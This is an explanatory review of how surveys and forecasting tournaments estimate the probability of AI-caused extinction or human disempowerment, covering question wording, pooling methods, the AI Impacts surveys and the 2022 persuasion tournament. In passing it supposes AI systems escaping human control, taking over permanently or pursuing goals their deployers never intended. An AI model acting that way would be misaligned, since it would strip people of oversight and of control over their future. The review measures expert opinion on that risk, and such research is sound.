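# Surveys and Forecasts of AI Existential Risk: How They Are Collected, Pooled and Checked

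## What a review of AI doom forecasts can measure

Forecasts of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are the probabilities people assign to AI wiping out humanity or permanently ending its control over its future. Researchers have collected them since about 2008, first at a conference on global catastrophes and later from machine-learning researchers, AI safety specialists, experienced forecasters and the general public. Reviewers gather these studies, assess how far they concern the same thing, and work out what conclusions the forecasts support when taken together.

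Figures that are all treated as estimates of AI doom can differ by a factor of about 300. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert answer to one question was 0.08%. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found a median of 25% among 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field.

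Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions. The 0.08% is the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, assuming slow AI progress. When the same panel was asked about the same death toll by 2100, assuming rapid progress, its median answer was 10%, which is 125 times as high. The 5% has no deadline and covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The summit question has a deadline of 2100 but doesn't specify a cause, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count, and one respondent had roughly that in mind.

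### Extinction, catastrophe and doom

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In the tournaments and panels that ask about it, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Rapid extinction would meet both definitions. A global catastrophe would not be existential if humanity recovered from it, and a permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

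Other writers define these terms differently. *Extinction of the human species* notes that *global catastrophic risk* has no single precise definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the catastrophic threshold at about 10% of humanity *affected*, so mass unemployment can count. The Economist, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), used "existential catastrophe" for an outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, which is close to extinction and excludes disempowerment.

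P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give one without a date or a definition. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Lists of such figures are hard to use. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions that definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions vary between entries.

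Respondents can interpret the same question differently. The summit attendees all answered one question about "permanent human disempowerment". One wouldn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad.

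### Median and mean

Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the arithmetic average, is 16%, because the one high answer contributes more than three quarters of the total. If that person answers 12% instead, the mean falls to 6% and the median stays at 5%.

These invented answers resemble the real ones. The answers from the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, by Kauk's calculation. A headline writer could accurately report either "5%" or "16%". The median is the middle answer, so making the highest answers even higher would raise the mean but not the median. Which figure is more suitable depends on what the reader wants it for.

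### What pooling does in medicine

A meta-analysis systematically combines the results of several studies and assesses their differences and biases. In medicine, it typically combines trials of one drug. Each trial counts deaths among patients who got the drug and patients who did not, so all the trials estimate the same measurable effect, with some error due to which patients happened to enroll.

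The basic method weights each trial by its precision. If trial *i* finds an effect *yᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ* (the typical size of its chance error), its weight is *wᵢ* = 1/*sᵢ*², and the pooled effect is

Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, with standard error 1/√(Σ*wᵢ*).

Suppose one trial finds that a drug cuts the death rate by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, and a larger trial finds a cut of 2 points, with a standard error of 1. The weights are 0.25 and 1, so the pooled cut is 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, which is smaller than either trial's. If the trials differ by more than chance can explain, reviewers usually switch to a model in which each trial has its own true effect, and estimate the average and spread of those effects.

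Pooling earns its keep here because every trial touches the thing in question. Patients lived or died, and somebody counted them.

### Opinion about a risk, and the risk

A survey of AI risk produces the same kind of numbers. The answers to the 2023 question have a standard deviation of 23.0 percentage points, so the standard error of their mean is 23.0/√1321, or about 0.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15.0% to 17.4%. This is a precise estimate of what such researchers think on average, provided that those who answered resemble those who didn't. It does not show that the risk itself lies in that range.

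One way to see why is to write each answer as

*xᵢ* = *r* + *b* + *eᵢ*,

where *r* is the risk, *eᵢ* is the error peculiar to respondent *i*, and *b* is the error that all the respondents share, say from reading the same essays or working in the same optimistic industry. Averaging *n* independent answers shrinks the contribution of the *eᵢ* in proportion to 1/√*n*. It does nothing to *b*. Medical trials can share a bias too, but there a better-designed trial can expose it by counting outcomes again. Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. The most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot supply the probability, as Seth Baum observes in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*.

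Two recent results show that the survey number can move a long way, or settle, for reasons that have little to do with *r*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median in the 40–60% range before the event, in response to almost the same question. The organisers had added the qualifier "unimpeded" and offered answer ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the original survey. But the audience was self-selected, which is an obvious possible explanation for much of the tenfold gap. Kauk put the original question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10%, with a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. Treating the models as independent respondents would give their mean a margin of error of about 0.6 points, but this precision would be misleading if they were repeating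 the same opinion. Kauk thinks the position is unlikely to be an independent judgment, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

There is still a real case for pooling forecasts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give the "wisdom of crowds" argument in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*: if each person has some slight signal of the truth, and people judge independently, a larger group's median should tend towards the right answer. They also explain that independence is doubtful in this field because respondents often fill in surveys at conferences and belong to close-knit research communities, and that shared biases can make a larger group less accurate. Whether respondents have any signal is even harder to check, since nobody can show that AI researchers have one about a unique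 event decades away.

How we should interpret survey results also depends on what *r* means. Frequentists define a probability as the rate at which something happens over many trials, and extinction has no such rate. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. An AI catastrophe will either happen or not, so *r* is perhaps best read as the degree of belief that a well-informed and careful person would hold today. Surveys may be a decent guide to that belief, but they may also reflect what a profession was comfortable saying in 2023, and the pooled figure would look the same in either case.

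### Earlier attempts to assemble the record

The oldest of the syntheses covers predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, not predictions of doom, but most of the same problems came up there first. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a timeline. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% likelihood, or the median if the source was a group of experts. If a prediction was for superintelligence, or for something short of human level, he used its date unadjusted, reasoning that the two kinds were about equally common and neither was frequent. The predictions disagreed widely, with a cluster 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

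A spreadsheet error produced the best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Grace, who reported the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), could find it only because the spreadsheet was public. It had no column for expertise. The column behind the finding apparently recorded how a prediction came about, with "expert authority" as one of eight options, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, 54% of predictions from researchers working on artificial general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but the groups' predictions no longer look alike.

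According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than demographically similar people who answer surveys. A review of public statements would therefore reach a different answer from a review of surveys, even if both pooled their forecasts in the same way.

Beard, Rowe and Fox gathered 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated the methods behind them for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Every source they found on AI rested on subjective opinion, whereas estimates for some other hazards, such as asteroid strikes, can draw on a historical record. They rated simple averaging of experts' estimates "medium" for rigour and "low" for handling uncertainty, and wanted more use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts typically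 revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's anonymous answers.

They also point out that multiplying medians can give a misleading overall probability. For example, three experts might put the probability of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of extinction given superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the experts' own overall probabilities of extinction by this route are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

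Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, combined their list with estimates from books, interviews and blog posts in a public spreadsheet. In May 2020, its AI entries ranged from 0.05% to 50%, and even similar-looking entries measure different things. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% is the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 10% is a reduction in the expected value of the future, and he called it "kind of a random number". One 5% figure, from the 2008 conference, is the chance of extinction by 2100. Another, from a survey of AI researchers, is the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aird warns users that the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, and that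 most entries within a category don't estimate exactly the same thing. The spreadsheet was last updated in May 2023.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, keeps the closest thing to a register of studies. Its list, also last updated in May 2023, has six surveys of AI experts and two of safety and governance specialists. In one of those two, respondents were asked which catastrophe scenarios were most likely but not how probable a catastrophe was, so its results could not be pooled with risk estimates.

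None of these is a meta-analysis of AI risk, and nobody appears to have published a formal one that pools the forecasts. A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), discusses the strengths and biases of expert surveys in narrative form. The closest thing to a pooled figure is about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, from *Dissolving AI Risk*, an informal essay that combines one community's forecasts through a model. One copy of Aird's spreadsheet also averages eight estimates of total risk, from all causes, to 18.2% per century. Those estimates are for different outcomes, including extinction, existential catastrophe, the end of present civilisation and a "global catastrophic risk", so it is unclear what outcome the 18.2% refers to. *Key concepts*, published by CSER, the Cambridge centre behind the Beard database, advises against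 combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

### The steps of a sound review

1. Gather the studies. Start with surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists, then add the forecasting tournaments and panels, which often compare domain experts (people chosen for knowledge of AI or another source of risk) with superforecasters (people chosen for accurate short-range forecasts, whatever their field). Polls of the public come last.
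2. Make the questions comparable. Sort them by outcome, deadline and condition, keeping conditional forecasts, which assume something such as rapid AI progress, apart from the rest. Look for framing effects, where new wording or a new answer format shifts the answers although the thing asked stays the same.
3. Check who answered and which numbers the authors reported. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't.
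4. Combine only the estimates that survive the first three steps, and show how much the result depends on the method.
5. Find out why forecasters disagree, since an average of two incompatible pictures of the future may describe neither.
6. Score the forecasters on resolved questions, the ones whose outcomes are already known.
7. Decide how much weight the numbers can bear in policy.

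## Gathering the surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

The earliest survey on record dates from July 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. They asked participants for their best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10%, 5% and 5%, respectively. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

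That is a thin foundation for a figure people still quote. The participants had come to discuss pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology as well as AI, so this was not really a survey of AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, although some people may have meant "zero" by them, and they told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. (They surveyed another conference in 2011, on machine intelligence, so a citation to "Sandberg and Bostrom" can mean either survey.)

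Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed people closer to the field in 2012 and 2013. Their 170 respondents came from four groups: a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Greek AI association, and a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29 of whom replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more loosely than AI Impacts later did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, with no date by which the outcome had to occur. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

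Respondents gave the worst outcome an average probability of 18%. The average was 24% among people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers, 8% among the most-cited authors, and 6% among members of the Greek association. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of groups. The 8% is a better estimate of what leading AI researchers thought at the time, though it rests on 29 people.

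### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the same survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her teams email people who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than relying on whoever attends a conference.

A 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML included Müller and Bostrom's five-outcome question, with two changes. HLMI now had to handle every task rather than most professions, which is a much higher bar. The worst outcome became "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which also covers terrible futures other than extinction. The median probability for that outcome was 5%. The earlier 18% was a mean, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers had become less worried.

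*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the next two rounds together. It was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and reviewers should use that version instead of the older preprint. The paper also covers a 2019 survey from outside the series, in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. People who describe the researchers' answer as a constant 5% usually omit this result.

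The 2022 round drew responses from 738 researchers from the same two conferences. The 559 who answered the five-outcome question again gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 5%, with a mean of 14%, and 48% of them gave it at least 10%. AI Impacts also began to ask directly about extinction, using two versions of the question. One got 149 answers with a median of 5%, and the other got 162 with a median of 10%.

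In October 2023 the survey grew to 2,778 researchers from six venues. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding venues had changed the results, and found that NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample. Every participant got the five-outcome question and one of three versions of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of each.

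Respondents to the general version estimated the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers had the familiar median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. The second version specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Among its 661 respondents, the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. Among its 655 respondents, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

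The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be likelier than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the answers to both were about equally spread out, the 3.2-point gap between the means is roughly three times its standard error, which makes chance a poor explanation.

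The five-outcome question got 2,704 answers. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The other means were 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral" and 18% for "on balance bad". The five means add up to 100%, but the five medians add up to only 75%, so the medians should not be presented as one forecast covering all the possibilities.

Grace and colleagues note that answers to this question were close to those on extinction, which might mean that most of the "extremely bad" futures respondents had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit that explanation, but the means fit it less well. "Extremely bad" is the broader category and the question assumes that HLMI will exist, both of which should raise its mean, yet it was 9%, against 16.2% on the general extinction question. People may give a bad outcome a lower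 probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

News reports usually quote the share of researchers who gave 10% or more. In 2023 this was 38% for "extremely bad", and 47%, 51% and 41% for the three extinction questions in the order above. The paper describes these shares inconsistently, as "at least a 10% chance" in the abstract but "greater than 10%" for the extinction questions in the results section. The medians show that the abstract's wording is correct. If the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%, at most half of the respondents answered above 10%, so the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

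In the 2023 survey, almost two-thirds of researchers put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so they don't divide neatly into a hopeful camp and a fearful one. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

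AI Impacts collected answers to its 2024 survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team invited authors who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general extinction question, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, with a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

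### People who work on the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who research long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared the survey at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field.

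Both questions asked how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research. In the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Neither question had a deadline. The medians were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

These probabilities could include happy futures that fall far enough short of the best one available, so they aren't probabilities of extinction and may not be probabilities of an existential catastrophe either. One respondent tried to compromise between that reading and one that counts only a ruined world, and would have given a lower number on the second reading. Another answered 50% to the second question, but thought the answer was more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Bensinger would count the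 loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas Toby Ord's definition requires the loss of most of it.

Answers also varied with where people worked. The five respondents from MIRI gave a median answer of 70% to the second question, compared with 26% at OpenAI. Leaving out MIRI's staff and everyone who named no employer only lowers the overall median from 30% to 26%, so MIRI doesn't account for the whole result. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

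Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed much the same community at around that time. Their 75 respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any point in the future. For one within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. Their definition included deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so it would be expected to produce higher estimates than Bensinger's second question, but the estimates were much lower. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also chose from a list of probabilities, whereas Bensinger's typed in their own.

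The most recent estimates from specialists are from February 2026, when 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security agreed to share their answers publicly. The summit, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, is the leaders' meeting that produced the 25% median. The question was: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest published answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

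With 59 answers and a standard deviation of 24 points, the mean has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 40%. Even the bottom of that range is well above any mean from the AI Impacts surveys, so the small sample can't explain the difference. The wording might explain some of it, because the question covered every cause, and a consistent respondent's answer for AI alone could be no higher. But the attendees' comments suggest that most were thinking about AI.

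### Answers in words

The newest survey of researchers can't be put on the same scale as any of these. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. Asked whether AI that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% chose "not at all plausible".

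Nobody can confidently convert "somewhat plausible" into a percentage, since one respondent might use it for a 3% chance and another for a 40% chance. A "major risk to humanity" also needn't be an existential one. The survey also asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Almost half expected a very good or fairly good effect, while 9.7% (ten people) expected an extremely negative one. That 9.7% isn't comparable to a probability from AI Impacts, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a wonderful future would probably tick one of the good boxes, and the results wouldn't show the 10% risk.

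The sample is also small. If the 103 respondents were a random draw from all AI researchers, the 30.4% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Nearly 44% of the respondents were in Europe.

News coverage can also mislead reviewers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same survey, mentions that more than four in ten researchers give at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. The rest of the survey has no estimate of this kind. But the figure is suspiciously close to the 41% that AI Impacts got in 2023 for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and it doesn't appear in Playtech's account. If Alliancy was quoting the older figure as background, a reviewer who entered it as a Cybernews result would count the same people twice. It should stay out of the file until someone has traced it to the original questionnaire.

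Several other surveys of researchers have the same limitation. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This figure measures how many respondents find the risk plausible, but not how large they think it is. Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk as their main concern. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also discusses this result.

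Verbal surveys are more useful for ranking worries. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% said the biggest danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI, 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents ranked their concerns similarly. About 83% thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of an AI causing a catastrophe. These answers are compatible with the extinction estimates, because someone who thinks deepfakes are nearly certain and extinction has a one-in-ten chance could call either one more concerning.

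### How steady the 5% is

The table lists the results by date. "HLMI outcome" means the worst of the five boxes, which assumes that HLMI will exist. A dash marks a figure that is missing from this record or doesn't apply.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Oxford conference | – | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | – | – |
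| 2012–13, four expert groups | 170 in all | HLMI outcome (existential catastrophe) | None | – | 18% | – |
| 2016, AI authors | 352 in all | HLMI outcome (e.g. extinction) | None | 5% | – | – |
| 2019, AI authors (Zhang) | 524 in all | HLMI outcome (e.g. extinction) | None | 2% | – | – |
| 2021, safety specialists (Bensinger) | 44 | Future far worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | None | 30% | 40% | – |
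| 2022, AI authors | 559 | HLMI outcome (e.g. extinction) | None | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023, AI authors | 2,704 | HLMI outcome (e.g. extinction) | None | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023, general version | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023, loss-of-control version | 661 | The same, from inability to control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023, 100-year version | 655 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
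| 2024, general version | – | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024, all three versions | 1,489 | As in 2023 | Mixed | – | 18.2% | 51% |
| February 2026, summit attendees | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% | – |
| October 2026, Cybernews | 103 | Major risk from self-improving AI | 5 years | Verbal scale | – | – |

The median for the HLMI outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It stayed the same between the last two surveys even though ChatGPT came out in that time and researchers brought forward their expected date for HLMI by 13 years. The distribution of answers did shift between those surveys, as the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

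The median tends to stay at 5% or jump to 10% because people like round numbers. In 2023, 42% of researchers gave the HLMI outcome a probability below 5%, 38% gave it 10% or more, and the remaining 20% gave it between 5% and just under 10%, presumably with most at exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of those who answered 5%. It jumps to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or more, because hardly anyone gives an answer in between, such as 7%.

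The 2024 rise in the median, from 5% to 10%, looks like a jump of this kind. The mean on the same question rose by only about 2 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Weighting the three 2023 versions by their number of answers gives a combined mean of 16.6%, with 47% of people at 10% or above. The equivalent figures for 2024 are 18.2% and 51%. The increase in the share is a bit too big to be chance, though the mix of versions may have differed between the years. Concern probably did rise, but only slightly, and about one researcher in twenty moving to 10% or above was enough to double the median.

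"About 5% since 2016" therefore fairly describes the results for one question up to 2023, as long as the 2% from 2019 is also mentioned. A safer summary of 2016 to 2024 is that the median answer from AI researchers was between 2% and 10%, depending on the year and the question, and that the mean was usually much higher.

Estimates differ widely between the groups surveyed. Safety specialists gave medians of 25% and 30% in the summit and Bensinger surveys, and 10% in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Müller and Bostrom had already found a threefold gap between AGI conference attendees and highly cited AI researchers who answered the same question. Seniority makes little difference. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

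Grace and colleagues found that even among ordinary AI researchers, participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. One explanation is that the arguments are good, and people who study them become more worried. Another is that people who are already worried choose to study them, and the most worried take jobs in AI safety. Both would produce the pattern in the table, and researchers can't distinguish between them with a survey that asks each person once.

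Comparing individual answers instead of medians also makes the gap between the groups look smaller. At least three-quarters of the summit attendees gave 14% or more. In the 2024 survey, 26% of AI researchers gave 25% or more, which put them at or above the median for the summit, a meeting for people who work on existential risk.

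## Gathering the forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In almost all the surveys covered so far, busy people gave a number once, and nothing depended on their answer. Forecasting tournaments are designed to get more careful answers. The organisers pick forecasters, often for their record of accuracy, and give them weeks or months instead of minutes. Participants write down their reasons, argue with one another and revise their forecasts. They can also earn money for forecasting well, so the organisers need a way to judge the forecasts.

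### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

For ordinary questions this is easy enough. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to identify the first superforecasters, tied each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and waited, as Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). A scoring rule then turns the result into a payment. One common rule, the Brier score, charges a forecaster the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a penalty of

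*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe.

Rewarding forecasters after the deadline doesn't work for questions about human extinction. Nobody could collect the winnings for predicting it correctly, and a prize due in 2100 wouldn't motivate many people today. The Brier score also gives forecasters very little incentive to be careful about small probabilities. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 1% raises their expected penalty by 0.009², or 0.000081, on a scale where the worst score is 1.

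In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and colleagues suggest supplementing accuracy scores with scores for predicting other forecasters' judgments. They focus on reciprocal scoring, which in its basic form pays participants for coming close to the median forecast of another group. The organisers can calculate these payments as soon as the tournament ends. Participants who expect the other group to be careful and well informed should submit their own best guess at the truth.

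The drawback is that the money rewards knowing what other people think. Someone who sees a danger that everyone else has missed, and knows the others have missed it, earns the most by predicting a low number. Organisers therefore need to ask separately for people's own probabilities, and reviewers need to check which answer a paper reports.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Both groups forecast the chances of extinction and of global catastrophe from several causes, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

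The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the teams so the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, participants read another team's work and could revise their forecasts once more.

For these questions, extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000. The table gives the median final forecasts from the tournament's full report.

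| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts' figure is fairly close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, especially since that question covered more outcomes.

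For 2030 the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts is 200, but I would be wrong to lean on it.

A median of 0.0001% is one in a million, and few people can tell by intuition whether they think a risk is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

For 2100, dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, which is 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. (Medians don't divide exactly, for the same reason that they don't multiply.) The groups are fairly close on this, but their estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity differ nearly sixfold, which accounts for most of the gap on extinction.

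Superforecasters were also less worried about extinction in general. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, says that domain experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. The 6% comes from experts in every field, so it isn't the total risk estimated by the AI experts who gave the 3% figure.

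### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and team competition with cash prizes would push them towards a shared answer rather than just two sets of medians. They did not reach a shared answer on most of the risks.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, and that the disagreement was especially large on long-run threats from AI. This was despite participants being able to earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants later complained that effort was uneven. One recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion,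 and another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent. Another participant thought the best discussions came late in the tournament. Low effort may partly explain why views changed so little, but it can't be the whole explanation if committed participants also held firm.

Karger and colleagues find the result puzzling if participants were Bayesians who methodically updated on clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and also overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be.

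The first pattern is weak evidence, because a person who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also give low risk forecasts for the next few years and high ones for the end of the century. The second pattern, overestimating other people's worry, fits the explanation better, although it might only mean that proponents of AI risk mostly talk to each other. Neither pattern explains why the superforecasters wouldn't change their forecasts.

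A lasting gap also isn't irrational in itself. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both judge a piece of evidence twice as likely to turn up in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't. Bayes' rule doubles each person's odds, raising their estimates to about 0.76% and 5.8%, so the gap is still almost eightfold. To close it, the superforecaster would have to find the evidence stronger than the expert does, or they would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence. It is harder to explain why so few people changed their estimates at all, unless they had heard most of the arguments before or found that the arguments on each side cancelled out.

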